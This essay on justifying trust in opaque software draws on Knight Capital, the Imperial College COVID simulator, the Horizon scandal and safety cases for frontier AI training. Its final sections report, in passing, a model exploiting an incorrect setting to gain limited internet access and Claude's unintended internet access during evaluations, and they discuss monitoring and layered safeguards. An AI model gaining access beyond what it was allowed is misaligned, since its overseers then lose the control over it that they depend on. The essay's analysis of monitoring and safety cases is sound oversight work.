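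A failure report's purpose also affects which causes stand out. The SEC was enforcing a rule that requires brokers to have adequate controls, so its order concentrates on missing controls. Knight agreed to pay $12 million (SEC, 2013) but neither admitted nor denied the findings. Companies that report on themselves have a reputation to protect. Anthropic states in its 2025 report that it never reduces the quality of its models because of high demand, and readers have no independent way to check that. But it has also disclosed several embarrassing mistakes that outsiders could hardly have discovered.

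Published cases are a poor guide to how common such faults are. Anthropic says it doesn't usually share as much technical detail as it did in 2025, when it made an exception because of the scope and complexity of the problems. Some faults are also discovered only when an accident elsewhere prompts people to look. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Claude had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times during evaluations, and that Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted a large review of past runs.

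The reports are also evidence against strong claims of opacity. People eventually traced Knight's losses to a missed server and a reused flag, and the faults in Claude Code to particular changes on particular dates. We would not expect such precise explanations if large systems were beyond human understanding. Some diagnoses came too late to prevent the damage, which suggests that the systems were opaque when people had to act, but not that they were permanently opaque.

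Like defect records, though, such reports mostly leave out failures that nobody could explain, since there is little reason to publish a report that identifies no cause. Anthropic's 2025 report contains a small exception. The engineers confirmed that the fault in choosing tokens had affected the model Haiku 3.5, and they suspected that it had also affected Sonnet 4. Despite extensive investigation, they could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4, so they undid the change there as a precaution, without finding out whether it had done any harm.

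## What can justify trust in such systems

When Anthropic's engineers could not reproduce the token fault on Sonnet 4, they went back to the earlier code. They had seen that code work, though they hadn't understood everything about it either. People who depend on a large old program often trust it for the same reason. Once the shop's software has ten thousand routines, its owner relies on them mainly because nearly all of last year's discounts seemed right. Philosophers disagree about whether a good record is enough, and about what other evidence anyone could ask for when nobody can survey the whole program.

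### Reliability in place of inspection

Durán and Formanek think people can have good reasons to believe results they can't check step by step. Their computational reliabilism adapts a theory of the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who holds that a reliable process justifies the beliefs it produces. In his example, a good cup of espresso from a reliable machine makes a good cup tomorrow more likely than a lucky good cup from an unreliable machine does. Durán and Formanek likewise hold that a simulation that gives trustworthy results most of the time justifies belief in its next result.

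Goldman's theory requires only that the process is reliable, not that anyone can show this. Durán and Formanek are stricter, and require anyone who relies on a method for establishing reliability to give reasons for trusting that method as well. A researcher might, for example, simulate how a city becomes segregated, starting from random positions. If the program that supplies the random numbers is faulty, she can't trust the results, however good the rest of the simulation is. Those reasons need support too, and Durán and Formanek admit they can't say where the chain ends.

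They name four sources of reliability. One is verification and validation. Verification tests whether a program correctly carries out the intended calculation, and validation tests whether the results match the world. The others are robustness (agreement between differently built models), a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. They consider expert knowledge a rather weak source for most simulations, though they can't measure how much reliability any of the four provides.

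One example of robustness comes from Ajelli and co-authors, who compared two epidemic simulations. One simulated individual Italians, and the other simulated populations that exchange travellers. The two agreed closely on when an epidemic would peak, but the second predicted infections in 5 to 10 per cent more of the population because it represented who meets whom in less detail. Their agreement is good evidence that the predicted timing didn't come from the peculiarities of one model. But both simulations started from exactly the same conditions, so comparing them couldn't have revealed a mistake in those conditions.

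These sources give uneven support for trusting the shop's program. The owner can verify the discounts, because the rule is short enough to apply by hand, but for many other routines nobody remembers what the right answer would be. The shop has no second program to compare with the first. The program has a long and growing record, but the experts who could interpret it are leaving. *Software Engineering Standards for Epidemiological Modeling* cites figures showing that, on average, only 20 per cent of a program's original developers are still on the project five years after its release, and none after ten.

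### Trust that software has to earn

Newman had already rejected this kind of answer. He thinks scientists should never take a simulation's results on trust. They do trust their colleagues, but he cites a study by Wagenknecht, who observed researchers deciding how far to rely on a colleague by asking her questions and seeing how well she could explain her work. Someone might have found the fault in a minute by asking the shop's second programmer what her routine did about missing ages, but nobody can question the routine itself in this way.

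Newman recommends better engineering. This is sound long-term advice, but it doesn't help the system's owner decide whether to believe its current results. Newman prefers certain engineering practices because studies link them to fewer or more easily corrected defects. That is evidence about the reliability of a process, so on this point his position is closer to Durán and Formanek's than it first appears.

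Other philosophers have compared simulations with human witnesses. People may believe their own memory and what others tell them unless they have a reason for doubt, and perhaps scientists may believe simulations on the same terms. Symons and Alvarado (2019) disagree in *Epistemic Entitlements and the Practice of Computer Simulation*, arguing that trust in a simulation needs empirical evidence, good engineering practice and established theory. A simulation is more like an instrument than an expert, and the scientists who build it may not be expert software engineers.

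The shop's fault supports them, since nothing about the program gave anyone a reason to doubt it. The comparison with instruments may even overstate how far software can be trusted. Hinsen (2023), in *Establishing trust in automated reasoning*, points out that a microscope with a small defect shows a distorted image, which an experienced user will recognise, whereas a small defect in a program can cause errors of any kind and size.

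In an earlier paper, *Can we trust Big Data?*, Symons and Alvarado argued that people need to clearly understand the nature of a system's errors before deciding how much to trust it. This requirement is probably too strong, since the 3/n bound holds even if nobody knows why a program fails. But it becomes more reasonable when conditions change, as when the shop starts selling online and more ages are missing.

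Humphreys concludes, more radically, that a theory of knowledge can no longer have human beings at its centre, since computers now carry out reasoning that no person can follow. Durán and Formanek note that he doesn't suggest a solution to opacity. It is hard to see what this would change for the shop, because even though nobody can follow all the steps, people chose the rule about 25, and people have to decide whether 23 is a sensible average for a group aged 30, 40 and unknown.

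Hinsen asks instead which programs independent reviewers could realistically examine. A script that draws one graph is small enough for a journal's reviewers, and a mathematical library has enough users to justify a professional audit. He thinks programs in between are the hardest to review, because they are too large for one volunteer and have too few users to justify the cost of an audit. The shop's program is one of these. He accepts computational reliabilism as a solution only for mature software, because users have not accumulated enough experience with other software. He also distinguishes a correct result from a merely plausible one. An average age of 23 is plausible even if it is wrong, and Hinsen regards software as opaque if its users can check only for plausibility.

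### What an update does to a good record

None of these positions fully avoids the difficulty that the long history that gives a program its record of success also made it opaque, because people kept changing it. Each change also produces a program slightly different from the one that the record describes.

Suppose the shop has checked 30,000 randomly chosen groups and found no mistakes. By the 3/n bound, it can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is at most 0.01 per cent. A programmer then changes how the program handles groups of more than six people, who make up 5 per cent of all groups. How much the old record is still worth depends on what she knows about her change:

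| Situation | Limit on the overall failure rate |
|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.01% |
| Afterwards, if it affects only large groups | 5.01% |
| The same, after 300 successful tests of large groups | 0.06% |
| Afterwards, if it may affect any group | None |
| The same, after 300 successful tests of random groups | 1% |

If she knows that the change doesn't affect smaller groups, the 28,500 or so smaller groups in the record still count. She has no record for the large groups, so the program could get all of them wrong. After 300 successful tests on large groups, their failure rate is at most 1 per cent, which adds only 0.05 percentage points to the limit on the total failure rate. (Each of the two limits has 95 per cent confidence, so the confidence in the total may be as low as 90 per cent.) If she doesn't know what else the change affects, she has to start again, and the same number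 of tests gives a limit on the total about 17 times as high.

So computational reliabilism still requires some understanding. This doesn't mean surveying ten thousand routines, but someone has to know which parts of the program each change affects, and in an opaque program often nobody does.

The programmer can recover some of the record by running the new version on the 30,000 old groups. If every answer is the same, the new version would have had the same record. This works well when an answer depends only on the group's ages, but less well when it also depends on stored data or other machines. It also can't test cases that never came up.

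Frequent updates make the problem worse. A shop that serves 600 groups a week will serve more than 600,000 in twenty years, but if it updates its program every week, no version handles more than 600. Even a week without errors can only limit the estimated error rate to 0.5 per cent. The owner could look at her programmers' record instead. If 300 updates in a row have caused no fault, by the same rule she can be fairly confident that at most 1 per cent of such updates cause one. This assumes that the next update will be like the earlier ones, which is doubtful if the experienced programmers have left or started using coding agents.

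A program can start to behave differently even if nobody edits it. Hinsen mentions that versions 2 and 3 of the programming language Python divide whole numbers differently. Version 2 rounds the average of 25, 25 and 26 down to 25, while version 3 gives about 25.33. The shop's rule happens to give the same result in both versions, because rounding down never brings an average of 25 or more below 25. If the rule were "25 or under", this group would lose its discount when the shop installed the new version.

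### The Imperial College simulator

In March 2020, epidemiologists at Imperial College London predicted about half a million British deaths from COVID-19 if the government took no measures. Their simulator strongly influenced the government, and its code drew much criticism after publication. *Software Engineering Standards for Epidemiological Modeling* reports that the public code seems to descend from a program that one developer wrote in the early 2000s. The public code has about 11,000 statements, which a programmer reading 12 a minute could finish in about 15 hours, so its length is hardly an obstacle to reading it all.

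Its structure is more of a problem. Half of the statements are in a single file, and about half of the code is extremely complex, mostly because of nested conditions. To know when a given line runs, a reader has to keep track of a long chain of them. Users also have to supply 40 to 50 items of data, and the program does little to check that they are sensible, so a stray value like the shop's -1 might well get through.

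The paper compares the project with standards for software whose failure could cost many lives. It finds no public specification, design document, test plan or maintenance manual. Imperial may have had such documents but was not obliged to publish them. The paper also cites evidence that software developed without such standards has at least ten times as many errors, but that evidence dates from the 1970s and early 1980s and may not apply to a small research program.

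Stephen Eglen, who was not on the Imperial team, ran the public code on two small supercomputers using the team's test files. His results matched some of the tables in Report 9, the Imperial report that had influenced governments. Eglen noted that this match does not show whether the code is correct. The shop's program would pass the same kind of test, because (30 + 40 − 1) / 3 is 23 on any computer.

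Still, Eglen's reproduction was useful. The public code differed from the version behind the report, so he was in effect comparing a program before and after an update. The changes evidently made no difference to the tables he reproduced. His results also made it unlikely that these figures depended on one machine or a copying mistake.

Comparing the predictions with those of an independently built simulation would be a better way to check whether they were correct, provided that the two teams hadn't made the same mistake. The accuracy needed also depends on the decision. An error that raised the predicted deaths from 450,000 to 500,000 would hardly have changed the case for acting, but one that reversed the ranking of two measures might have led a government to choose the worse one.

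### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

In English courts, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors who wanted to use a computer's records to show that it had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, considered this impractical. It thought that most computer errors were either immediately detectable or due to wrong data. The fault in the shop's system is neither. Parliament repealed section 69 in 1999, and the courts returned to an older presumption that a machine was working unless there was evidence that it wasn't.

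Around that time, the Post Office was introducing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. Horizon sometimes showed shortfalls that didn't exist. The Post Office demanded the money from subpostmasters, the self-employed people who ran the branches, and prosecuted hundreds of them for offences such as theft and false accounting. In the civil case Bates v Post Office (2019), the judge, Peter Fraser, found that the original Horizon was "not remotely robust". The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, and in 2024 Parliament passed an Act that quashed hundreds more.

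Evidence of a fault can rebut the presumption, but in these cases most of that evidence was in Post Office and Fujitsu records. A subpostmaster could see that her accounts didn't balance but couldn't find out why. The system was far more opaque to her than to the people whose word the court relied on.

Relying on a good record in such cases also creates a statistical problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 branches balance their accounts every month for ten years, which makes 1.2 million accounts. The software creates a false shortfall in one account in 10,000, or 120 in total, and theft causes another 120 shortfalls. The software is right 99.99 per cent of the time, but it causes half of the shortfalls. A court sees only the accounts with shortfalls, so the 99.99 per cent figure is very weak evidence about the defendant.

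The record can also mislead. If an owner assumes that the software works, a complaint about a false shortfall looks like an excuse, and a conviction looks like another case in which the software was right. Durán and Formanek include failures in the history that supports or undermines trust, but people can count only the failures they recognise. Symons and Alvarado's refusal to trust software by default is a better starting point here, because it would have required the Post Office to investigate before accusing anyone.

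Updates also matter in court. Fraser found that the version in use at the time of the trial was far more robust than the original, but that was no reason to believe figures from fifteen years earlier.

In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption in criminal cases. Restoring section 69 alone might not help much with an opaque system. Someone would again have to certify that the computer had been working properly, and the shop's manager could have done so in good faith. It would probably be more useful to require the owner to disclose known faults, complaints from other users, and the changes made to the version that produced the evidence.

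### Which remedies fit which opacity

A modular redesign reduces interaction between routines. The shop's programmers could make the age routine return either an age or an explicit "unknown" that no other routine can add as a number, so the averaging routine would have to handle the missing age. But a redesign is such a large update that most of the old program's long track record would no longer apply. The owner would gain a program that people can understand, but she would be wise to run both versions side by side for a while.

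Provenance records help preserve the history of a system by showing where code and data came from and why people changed them. In the Imperial case, outsiders couldn't identify the exact code behind the report. *Software Engineering Standards for Epidemiological Modeling* argues that code alone can never show what its authors intended, and that people also need the specification, design documents and tests. But developers can record only what they know, and Anthropic's engineers didn't know everything their workaround for the missing token was doing.

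A written specification can also reduce how much code people need to read. Hinsen's example is sorting a list. Some of the many ways to do it are hard to follow, but anyone can check that the new list has the same elements as the old one and is in order, which is all the specification requires. For scientific software, he would also like researchers to copy and adapt the pieces of code they need, so that each project has a small program its users understand. However, every adapted copy needs its own review and starts with a shorter track record.

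When the reason for a line of code is lost, programmers can remove it and see what changes. Suppose one group in 50 has seven members, and one in 25 of those has an average age of at least 24 but below 25. Removing the forgotten line about groups of seven would change the discount for one group in 1,250. By the 3/n rule, a programmer would need to test about 3,750 random groups for a 95 per cent chance of seeing an effect. The test might show her what the line does, but not why someone wanted it. If another line does the same job, the test can also mislead her, just as removing one of several duplicate pages from training data can.

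None of this would explain the 0.37 in the small network. Interpretability research tries to do that by finding out what weights, or groups of them, contribute to a network's behaviour. Researchers in this field also use removal tests, switching off a unit and watching the output, but they then have to work out what the unit represents, which no author ever knew. Even a complete account of a model's weights would not have helped anyone find Knight Capital's eighth server.

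Faults in a training pipeline may need both kinds of remedy. The graders that could see a model's reasoning were a fault in ordinary code, which people could find by examining the process. The fault's effect on the weights is a separate matter. OpenAI presented evidence that its models' reasoning had remained useful for monitoring, and Redwood Research reviewed it and mostly agreed. This review was a kind of process audit, in which outsiders examine how a company checks its work as well as the finished product. Redwood Research has offered to review similar documents for other companies, but can do so only if they accept.

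### Safety cases for training runs

Industries such as aviation and nuclear power collect evidence of this kind in safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed them as one way for developers of the most capable models to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

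OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, extends the idea to training. OpenAI now believes developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement-learning run for their most capable models. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear reactors, because new and complex behaviour emerges as models become more capable.

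*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes the guidelines in more detail. The documentation must cover the training itself, the isolation of the model from other systems, and live monitoring. A colleague from outside the group that wrote it then writes a dissent report on any weaknesses in the argument, with an independent assessment of the risk. The training team must respond to the report. Senior leaders review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If nobody responds in time to a high-priority alert, training stops automatically.

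Several of these rules are suited to opacity that comes from scale and history. OpenAI wants to keep tamper-proof records of what its agents do, which is a form of provenance. It wants researchers to run removal tests on the training process to find the causes of serious misbehaviour. It also wants a plan for pausing every affected run if someone discovers a problem that undermines the safety case, so that nobody keeps relying on the safety case after its assumptions have failed. The dissent report also resembles what Newman has in mind, since it makes someone responsible for being sceptical.

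However, a safety case is limited by what its writers know about the system. If nobody knows that a grader can see the model's reasoning, the safety case won't mention it, and the dissent report may not either. According to 卜, the monitoring is supposed to catch nearly all misbehaviour of known types, which doesn't establish how much it catches of other types. Durán and Formanek's chain of reasons has the same problem, because a safety case that relies on a monitor also needs evidence that the monitor works.

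Training also makes the problem of updates unusually severe. Every step changes the weights, so a test at the start of a run examines a model that will soon no longer exist. OpenAI seems to recognise this. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), it explains that it relies more on isolation and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of a model's behaviour. By then it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage.

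OpenAI also relies on several layers of protection. How much this helps depends on whether the layers fail together. If two safeguards each miss one dangerous action in ten and their failures are independent, only one dangerous action in 100 gets past both, but if they miss the same actions, one in ten still does. In a large system whose parts interact in unknown ways, nobody can simply assume that the failures are independent.

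Outside evaluators can help because they may not share the developers' assumptions. OpenAI paused its most advanced training in September, after a model exploited an incorrect setting to gain limited access to the internet, and resumed on 1 October with additional safeguards. Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that three weeks later, the AI safety evaluators Redwood Research and METR said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. Any safety case that assumed the vulnerable parts of the system were secure would have been wrong.

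Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Mowshowitz isn't sure that OpenAI's safety cases would be enough, but thinks they would be a great improvement if the company fully carried them out. A standards body could help make the cases comparable, though its founders would be setting standards for their own work. Evaluators' findings are also hard to interpret without knowing how much of a system they could examine. Several vulnerabilities found in a tenth of a system would be much more worrying than the same number found in all of it.
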